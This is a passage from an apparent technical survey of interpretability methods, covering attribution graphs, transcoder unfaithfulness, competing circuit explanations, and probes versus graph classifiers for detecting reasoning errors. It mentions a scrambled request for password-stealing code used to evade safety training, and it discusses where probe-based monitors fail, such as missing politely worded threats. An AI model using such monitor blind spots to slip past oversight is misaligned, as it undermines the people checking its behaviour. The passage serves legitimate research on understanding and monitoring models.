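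These experiments measure what happens when researchers edit a model, not whether reading a circuit helps a person understand it better. *Circuit Tracing* doesn't measure how coherent its groups of features are, leaving that judgment to readers. Researchers could test understanding directly by showing some people the circuit and others a saliency map or a circuit with shuffled labels, then asking everyone to predict how the model will respond to a new change. For example, with the sum 36 + 59, someone who understood the graph should predict that suppressing "ends in 9" changes the last digit but not the tens digit, and shouldn't be confident that the answer will be 92.

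### A reporting checklist

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, scores each circuit in six ways because a single faithfulness score can depend so heavily on the replacement. For a single-prediction circuit, a report that lets readers check the explanation would include:

- the model, the full prompt, the model's answer, the target and the contrast input
- the type of node, the number of nodes and edges, and the share of the network they make up
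- what replaced the activations outside the circuit, whether the test replaced nodes or edges, and the score with at least one other replacement
- the raw target values for the model, the contrast input and the circuit, along with the circuit's own answer
- the number of candidate circuits, and the winner's score on a contrast input that played no part in choosing it
- results for random circuits of the same size, both when run alone and when removed
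- the predictions for each perturbation, written down beforehand, including which parts shouldn't change and which predictions failed
- the strength and layer range of each perturbation, with results for other settings
- for a replacement model, the completeness and replacement scores, and any effects that the method guarantees
- how the circuit does on paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged, and on prompts with a different name or fact, which should change it

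## How a traced explanation can mislead

An attribution graph can omit the step a reader wanted explained, even if every edge it shows is correct. It can also show steps that the original network never performed.

### Why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph in *Circuit Tracing* has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. This explanation is accurate but nearly useless, since it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was already in the prompt. The graph doesn't explain why the attention heads copied this word rather than another.

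Researchers knew the likely answer from much smaller models, which contain induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The graph doesn't show this because the attention weights are held fixed, and those weights are what needs to be explained.

In one multiple-choice question, Haiku is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph traces the answer to features for the letter B and for text that follows "(B)". It doesn't show how the model found the right option, and in this case a reader can't easily guess.

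When the strongest path in a traced explanation runs almost directly from a copy of the answer in the prompt to the output, the explanation may leave out the role of attention. This is an obvious risk when the model answers questions about a supplied document.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. They start from the same attention score as ACC++, written here as $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$ for a head at position $q$ that could attend to position $k$. Sparse autoencoders split each stream into features with directions $v_i$ and activations $a_i$, which gives

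$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term in the sum pairs a feature at the attending position with one at the position it attends to. (ACC++ instead uses directions taken from the head itself.)

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore put features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's share separately. However, this gives up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that edges through MLPs are linear.

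In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. Other heads had already added to the "Sally" token the information that it came after "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the information that determined where the copying heads attended, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

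For the multiple-choice question about the war, the attention heads attended to the option whose tokens had active "correct answer" features. Weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C supported this account. But the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured part of the computation.

In another case, the same edges could lead to opposite answers. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic noun features and some banana features feed into the judgement, but different heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features these heads read flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original kind of graph would have shown similar banana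 features behind both answers without explaining why the answers differed.

This method is a big improvement, but it explains a head's score for only one position at a time. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for the others, and the method doesn't automatically identify what kept the head from attending to them. The number of feature pairs is also a problem, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for every head.

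There are several ways to reduce that number:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable components. A head's score is high when the two positions match in one of them.
- Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the tool for Qwen3-1.7B mentioned earlier, uses sparse units from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in place of attention. Kamath and colleagues tried other replacements for attention layers and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.
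- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. However, an explanation of the retrained model doesn't explain a prediction that the original one made.

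### Computation that no feature captures

In another example from *Circuit Tracing*, a user asks Haiku for an Office macro that steals passwords, scrambling the letters of the request and capitalizing them at random. Haiku refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before its reply, but almost every node on the scrambled text is an error node, so the trace stops there and doesn't show what in the request activated those features.

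The transcoder learned its features from ordinary text, and it has too few to cover every concept the model represents. Its errors are therefore likely to be largest on unusual inputs, such as prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

This is hard to detect from a transcoder's average score. After Friedman and Song edited a fact in Gemma, the replacement score was only 0.49 on the edited Eiffel Tower prompt, but it hardly fell on prompts about related facts that they hadn't edited. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text, didn't restore the scores. It is therefore worth checking the replacement score for the prompt being explained, and whether the error nodes are on the words that matter.

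Better transcoders help a little, but they won't eliminate error nodes soon. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers instead of fixing the same number for every layer. With 360 active features per token in both cases, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over 100 prompts.

For the scrambled request, going back to patching in the original network would probably be more useful, with a harmless request, scrambled in the same way, as the contrast input. Patching has no error nodes because it doesn't reconstruct anything, but it would identify attention heads and MLPs, which are harder to label.

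### Features that matter because they are silent

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, which keeps them manageable. But an answer sometimes depends on a feature that stayed inactive.

Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for known names and familiar questions suppress. Suppose that a question about a person contributes 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and that recognising the name contributes −4:

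| Name in the question | From the question | From recognising the name | Total | "Can't answer" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | −4 | −1 | Inactive, so missing from the graph |
| Michael Batkin (invented) | 3 | 0 | 3 | Active |

The graph for Michael Jordan omits both the "can't answer" feature and the edge that suppressed it, so a researcher could study every node without learning why the model answered at all.

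The omission matters most when a model makes something up. If it makes up an answer about which sport an obscure person plays, a useful explanation would show why its "can't answer" features failed to activate, but a graph of active features can't show that. More generally, these graphs are poor at explaining why a model didn't refuse, hesitate or mention something.

*Circuit Tracing* found the suppressed features by pairing prompts that contained known names with prompts that contained invented ones, then looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can then add those features to the graph, along with the edges that suppressed them. This is the best remedy so far, but researchers must guess what is missing, so they are less likely to find things they weren't looking for. They could instead remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones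 become active, but this would take many runs and would miss any feature that two others suppress independently.

Studying the connections between features across all prompts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Many of those connections are meaningless interference. A natural filter is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together, but this would also remove important connections. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter would discard the connection between them.

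### A transcoder that memorises

The failures so far are omissions. A graph can also describe a mechanism that doesn't exist in the original network.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, builds a very simple case. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

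A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognises $p$ and writes $p$ as the output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder has memorised $p$, whereas the original network treats it like any other input. The transcoder memorises $p$ because training rewards having few active features. Handling $p$ as the network does takes three features, one for each 1 in $p$, while memorising it takes only one. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

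A calculation shows how this would mislead someone. Set $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the feature's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the output is exactly right. Now lower the first number from 1 to 0.9:

| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the transcoder, the second output depends on the first input, but in the original computation it does not. Both give the same outputs on $p$, so the error appears only when someone changes the input.

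Olah's suggested remedy is to compare Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the first three rows and columns are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature. Calculating the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a real model, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average.

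In a note he presents as very preliminary, Olah points out that a transcoder might learn to match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism. He adds that a perfect match may not be desirable if the original neurons each store several concepts.

### Do real transcoders match the original?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applies a similar check to transcoders for real language models. It finds that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. These "neuron features" account for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of many of the models.

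In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The features that the MLP already had as neurons scored about the same on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP's local behaviour therefore came from these neuron features.

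This result is worrying for attribution graphs, but the remaining features aren't necessarily useless. When the researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the transcoder's best feature was most active on the right phrase for 75.6% of phrases, compared with almost none for individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the original model represents such concepts. Their check also covers only very small changes to the input, and large interventions might give different results.

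They also compared graphs made from neurons with graphs made from per-layer transcoders, which is close to the comparison Arora and colleagues had called for. One family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons at practical sizes, but another didn't. On a different test, neurons with a small trained correction matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

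### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also skip steps that the original network takes, as one may have done with Copenhagen and Denmark.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, argues that training encourages such shortcuts. It shows that in a small Boolean network, where the right circuit is known, a CLT can replace a multi-step route with a sum of one-step routes that gives the same output.

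To see why training would reward this, take a network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. When both XORs are true, a faithful CLT needs three active features, two in the first layer and one in the second. A shortcut needs only one, which recognises that exact combination of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and writes all three results.

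The sparsity penalty for an active feature is $\tanh(c\, \lVert W \rVert\, a)$, where $W$ joins together everything the feature writes. (Here $c$ and $a$ are the penalty's constant and the feature's activation, not inputs to the network.) If both are 1 and each result is a separate vector of length 1, the penalties are

$$\text{faithful: } 3 \tanh(1) \approx 2.28, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94$$

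The shortcut needs a different feature for each combination of inputs, but the penalty applies only to active features, so the many inactive ones add nothing to it. Penalizing what a feature writes to each layer separately would narrow the gap but not close it. The length would become $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, and the penalty would rise only to 0.98.

Transcoders are trained to match the original network at every layer, which leaves them less room to use a different method than if they only had to match the final output. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same contents in memory after every step. This is a reasonable defence of transcoders in general, but it is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature can match the output of layer 10 using only what was available at layer 1, so the steps in between need not affect it.

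It is less clear how often this happens in language models. The 2026 paper offers preliminary evidence that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Either account could be right, since the model may really use a shallow lookup and the per-layer version may have added steps. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful. This is fairly weak evidence, because a feature that truly combined several layers would also be unlikely to resemble any one neuron.

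A researcher can check for a shortcut by building both a CLT graph and a per-layer graph. If an intermediate step appears only in the per-layer graph, the researcher can suppress it in the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the researcher would suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer and measure whether the Copenhagen features weaken in later layers. If they do, the CLT graph has left out a step that the model uses.

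### Parts that look unnecessary

Perturbing the original network can also mislead, because other components may take over after an ablation, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. The two-unit network used earlier to criticise pruning is an extreme case, because removing $a$ switches $b$ on and leaves the output unchanged.

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of Haiku's attention heads to stop the model from copying "Sally". When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect the cause is the "hydra" effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token once an earlier one stops, but they haven't studied it in detail.

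If ablating a part changes the output much less than the part's direct contribution would suggest, other parts may be compensating. The best remedy is to run the ablation twice, once with the rest of the network frozen and once with it free to respond. The frozen run estimates how much the part contributed to the original answer, and the free run shows whether the model can do without it. In the two-unit network, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 with $b$ frozen and by 0 with $b$ free. Both results are correct, but only the first explains the original prediction.

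Freezing also blocks a component's ordinary indirect effects, so one that works mainly by changing where later heads attend will look less important than it is.

### Several explanations that all fit

Even if a circuit passes all the tests, a different one might too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly.

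Researchers first looked for circuits that computed XOR on their own, and found 85. They then treated the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found 25 different interpretations that matched the activations exactly. Some circuits had more than one interpretation.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tested two ways to compute XOR:

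| $A$ | $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ NAND $B$ | (not $A$) AND $B$ | $A$ AND (not $B$) | $A$ XOR $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes OR and NAND, then combines them with AND. The other computes the next two columns and combines them with OR. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

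One network can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is $A + B$, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron can be described as computing OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", or NAND if values below 1.5 do, and both descriptions fit every input.

Méloux and colleagues argue that this is a problem for any claim to have found *the* explanation. Scientists often accept several explanations of the same thing, but usually because these answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Here the question and the rules for simplifying are the same, yet the explanations conflict about which steps the network takes. If they all pass the tests, passing is weak evidence for any particular one.

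One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. It is enough if the explanation lets people predict what a model will do and change its behaviour. On this view, people may want a single true account more for psychological reasons than because engineering requires one. For readers who think uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues also consider using stricter criteria and requiring several kinds of evidence at once.

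The pragmatic reply seems right for many purposes. Someone who wants to reduce a model's gender bias can judge a circuit by whether editing it reduces the bias, and it matters little if another circuit would have worked as well. But the strength of the reply depends on the range of predictions tested. Olah's memorised feature predicts the output for $p$ perfectly but fails when one number changes. And for someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, the explanation must also get the intermediate steps right.

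A six-neuron network with four basic inputs is also very different from a language model. A circuit for a whole task in a large model has to reproduce thousands of outputs, which would rule out many alternatives, but there are also vastly more possible circuits. A circuit for a single prediction is less constrained because it has only one output to reproduce. The extra constraints must come from the activations in the original run and from perturbations.

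Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem because each prompt has only one unpruned graph once a researcher has chosen the transcoder, the target and the rules for calculating edges. But the transcoder isn't unique. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and these accounted for about 14% of feature activations. Two such transcoders could still lead to the same explanation if different features fall into the same groups. A researcher could test this by tracing a prediction with both and checking whether the two graphs predict the same results from perturbing the original model.

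## Probes and circuits tried on the same predictions

A graph of how a model reached an answer should help tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can compare it with a probe by using both on the same predictions and counting the errors each one catches.

### Detecting wrong steps from their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Meta in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K. The model wrote out its working, and a larger Llama model labelled each step right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, the researchers also used a program to check whether each step preserved the expression's value, and kept only the steps on which both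 checks agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

CRV then processes each remaining step as follows:

1. Build an attribution graph at the step's last token, using per-layer transcoders, and prune it.
2. Summarise the graph in three families of numbers. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy (how spread out the output probabilities are). Node statistics cover activations, influence and the number of features in each layer. Topological statistics cover connections, such as path lengths and how dense the graph is.
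3. Feed these numbers to a classifier made of many small decision trees, trained to predict whether the step is wrong.

The probes it competed with used the model's activations at one layer, averaged over all the tokens in the step.

The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one:

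$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}\big)$$

Suppose two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong step scores higher in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| Graph statistics with logistic regression | 76.4 | 89.5 | 73.8 |
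| Best method without a graph | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Linear probe | 52.91 | 54.22 | 55.86 |
| Small neural network probe | 53.63 | 54.41 | 56.02 |

The best methods without a graph used only the model's output scores. The second row uses logistic regression, as the linear probe did, so CRV's advantage comes from the graph statistics and not from a more powerful classifier.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a detector look more usable than it is. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of those errors, CRV also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, compared with about 9,080 for the linear probe.

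### What the graph classifier picks up

CRV is itself a kind of probe that differs from the others mainly in its input. It can show that correct and incorrect steps produce different graphs without showing what caused an error.

CRV's input includes the model's confidence, measured by output probability and entropy, but these explain only a small part of the result. Each alone gave an AUROC of about 60–62 on arithmetic, and removing all the global statistics lowered CRV's score only from 92.47 to 89.62.

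Removing the topological statistics mattered least, leaving a score of 90.89, while removing the node statistics left 88.31. So most of the signal on arithmetic remains without any direct description of how the nodes connect. A probe trained on the transcoders' feature activations, with no edges traced, might do nearly as well, and it would be a much more informative comparison than a probe on averaged activations. The node statistics also include the influence of error nodes. If wrong steps tend to be unusual text that the transcoders reconstruct badly, CRV may partly be detecting transcoder failures.

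Another problem is that a graph traced from the end of "7 * 14 = 98" explains what the model predicts after "98", not why it multiplied 7 by 14. Zhao and colleagues also tried tracing from the token just before each step. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell to 85.95, but on GSM8K it stayed about the same, at 70.32. A graph from that point can't contain the error, since the model hasn't written it yet. On word problems, CRV may therefore be detecting that a mistake is likely, perhaps because the problem is hard.

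The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

When trained on arithmetic, CRV did worse on GSM8K than the 62.55 achieved using the output scores alone. Two of the results are below 50, so in those cases the classifier tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Different tasks may have different signatures of error, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but a classifier that had learned quirks of each dataset would produce the same pattern. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, which fits both explanations equally well.

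### Stronger probes

A linear probe score of 54.22 on arithmetic is suspiciously low. On GSM8K and the Boolean task, the probes did best at layer 0, which holds the token vectors before any attention head or MLP has acted on them. Averaging those vectors discards the order of the tokens and leaves little more than a list of which ones the step contains. Zhao and colleagues report that probes on the last token did slightly worse, so averaging may not be the only problem.

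Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, got much better results by choosing the token more carefully. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers and probed it at the equals sign, just before the answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. The detector flagged an error if the two predictions differed.

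They also matched the probe to the way the model seems to represent digits, which is around a circle. With $x$ for the activation vector and two learned directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, the predicted digit is

$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\, \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x)$$

where atan2 gives the angle of the point with those two coordinates. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, but a probe that places the digits along a line has to put them at opposite ends. The linear version failed, while the circular one predicted digits about as well as a small neural network.

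In the later layers, most of the error detectors were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes apparently weren't just computing the sums themselves, because at layer 5 other probes could already recover the digits being added, with 88–100% accuracy, but no probe could reliably recover the answer until much later layers.

Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on addition steps inside GSM8K problems. This figure isn't comparable with CRV's transfer score of 57.04, because Sun and colleagues used a different model, roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps, a fixed format for equations, and only addition. Their result shows that CRV hasn't yet been tested against a good probe, but not that such a probe would beat it.

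*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists some suitable methods for comparison. One is ReProbe, a small transformer trained on the last-layer activations of all the tokens in a step, without averaging them into a single vector.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026) reports less encouraging results for probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that write long chains of reasoning. On the larger model's wrong answers, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the reasoning unrecoverable. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

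Length could matter for CRV too. Zhao and colleagues cut each solution off at its first error, so a wrong step always comes last and follows the longest stretch of text. A longer text can also produce a larger graph. None of their baselines uses length, so it is unclear how much of CRV's score a token count would match.

The closest thing to a replication is *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions using documents found by a search. It also trains a classifier on attribution graphs, but each node represents a token at one layer. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and were less concentrated on a few nodes. The classifier was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right. This supports the idea that graphs contain information about errors, but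 asking the model is a weak baseline, and Guo and colleagues didn't test a probe on the model's activations.

They then used the graphs to design a change to the model's attention. The change strengthened attention among the words of the question in early layers, halved early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with both useful and distracting documents rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is promising, but they compared the change only with the unmodified model, so other changes to attention might have helped as much.

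### Correcting one error

The clearest advantage of a graph over a probe is that it identifies a specific part to change. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)). Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 when it should have added the remaining 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

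The example shows that the feature helped determine which operation the model chose, but not that the researchers had found the cause of the mistake. Only an addition and a multiplication were left at that point, so anything that made multiplication less likely was likely to lead to the right operation. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so lowering the logit for "Multiply" might have had the same effect. The model probably ignored the brackets because of something earlier in the network.

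In a second example, Zhao and colleagues strengthened a multiplication feature and corrected a minus-sign error. Two successes show that such corrections are possible but are little evidence of how often the method works. A proper test would apply the same rule to hundreds of flagged steps, compare it with changing random features of similar strength, and count how many correct steps it spoils. The researchers describe the interventions as exploratory and don't offer them as a general solution.

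### Tracing a probe's score

CRV uses graphs in place of a probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graph to explain a probe's score on one prompt. Its method, Concept-Targeted Attribution (CTA), traces the features that produced the score.

They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning on the last token of each text. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation vector for toxic sentences and $\mu^-$ the average for harmless ones, the probe's direction and score are

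$$w = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}, \qquad S = w \cdot x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer. This score has the same form as a logit, so the tracing method hardly changes. The graph simply starts from $S$ at layer $\ell$ instead of from a logit at the end of the network. For each concept, they chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, provided that the probe was also fairly accurate there.

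For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the most likely next token, then removed features based on which graph they appeared in. The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-2B and the share of prompts where the most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
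| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two sets of features look almost independent. The model's toxicity score can fall by well over half without changing its next token, and the next token can change with hardly any effect on the score. These results measure the difference between representing a concept and using it for the next prediction.

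The method partly guarantees this separation. Features found only in the probe's graph are ones that pruning had already left out of the token's graph as unimportant to the token. The 0% result is good evidence that pruning correctly excluded them, but it would be more surprising if the researchers had chosen the features without looking at the token's graph.

The order of the layers guarantees part of the opposite result. The network's layers run from 0 to 25, with the toxicity probe at layer 22 and the truthfulness probe at layer 14. A feature in a layer after the probe can change the next token but not the probe's score. A fairer test would remove only the token's features that come before the probe.

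The features shared by both graphs are the best evidence against a clean separation. About 166 of the 356 features in the toxicity probe's graph were also in the token's graph, as were about 190 of the 358 in the truthfulness probe's graph. Removing these shared features lowered both scores more than removing the features found only in the probe's graph did. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text use "causally non-overlapping circuits", which seems too strong because about half of each probe's features are also in the token's graph.

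Truthfulness is also a weaker case because removing the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. Some features missing from the token's graph therefore still affected the token.

The toxicity result held up in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the probe's own features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no tokens. For truthfulness, removing the probe's own features left the score at 0.11, but that probe was only 55.2% accurate, and only about 11 features were unique to its graph. With so little to trace, the result is better evidence about the probe than about how the model handles truth.

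### A concept can matter later

A model may use a concept later in its reply even if removing the concept's features leaves the next token unchanged. Suppose a user ends a message with an insult, and the chatbot begins its reply with "I", which could continue as "can help" or "won't respond to that". Removing the toxicity features might leave "I" unchanged but change the rest of the reply, because attention heads at later positions can retrieve information from the end of the insult.

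Even for the next token, the test detects only a change in which token is most likely. If the probability of "I" fell from 90% to 50% and no other token overtook it, the result would still count as no effect.

Researchers could test whether the concept matters later by removing the same features, letting the model write a full reply, and comparing it with replies produced after removing random features. Researchers could then trace back the first token that differs to see whether the toxicity features contributed to it. Until someone does this, the toxicity result supports only the claim that the removed features weren't needed for one token.

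### What sets off a probe

CTA may be most useful for checking what a probe has learned. The toxicity probe's training data paired each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, so that the probe couldn't rely on topic words. But two features from the first layer still predicted much of its score. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, and the other to swear words and slurs. A probe that depends on such words could easily miss a politely worded threat and flag a news report that quotes an insult.

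The sentiment probe's most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect reviews in general. One of the main features behind the truthfulness probe responds to place names. This fits training data full of statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka", but it is a poor basis for a general lie detector. These findings rest on correlations between features and scores, so they still need to be tested by removing the features or changing the text.

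Palit and colleagues also used the shape of the graphs to predict a probe's accuracy at each layer. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. However, beyond the early layers, graphs from neighbouring layers were nearly identical, and the test allowed one layer to be in the training data and its neighbour in the test data. In Llama, once the researchers removed the average difference between concepts, the correlation was only 0.34, with a margin of error that included zero. The prediction also has little practical use, because testing a probe on held-out examples takes far less computation than building thousands of graphs.

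### Using a probe to choose what to trace

CRV needs a graph for every step it checks, and its three datasets contain about 291,000 steps. It also needs transcoders for every layer. Zhao and colleagues trained these on 32 data-centre GPUs, and they present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor. For most purposes, it makes more sense to run a probe on everything and trace only a few of the cases the probe flags.

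If 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe described earlier, with its 43% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would flag 430 of them and 990 others that were not. Tracing 1,420 conversations is much more manageable than tracing 100,000, but about 70% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and the probe would have missed 570 high-stakes ones.

A sensible way to combine the methods would be:

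1. Set the probe's threshold according to how many cases people have time to examine.
2. For a sample of flagged cases, trace the probe's score. If it comes from a quoted insult or a place name, the case may be a false alarm, and there may be no need to explain the model's answer.
3. For the remaining cases, trace the answer from the token where something went wrong.
4. Look for features that appear in both graphs, since these could connect what the probe detected with what the model did. Remove them, and compare the effect with removing random features.
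5. Trace some cases that the probe didn't flag, chosen at random or from user complaints. Otherwise the investigation will inherit the probe's blind spots.
6. Add the false alarms and missed cases to the probe's training data, and test it again on new examples.

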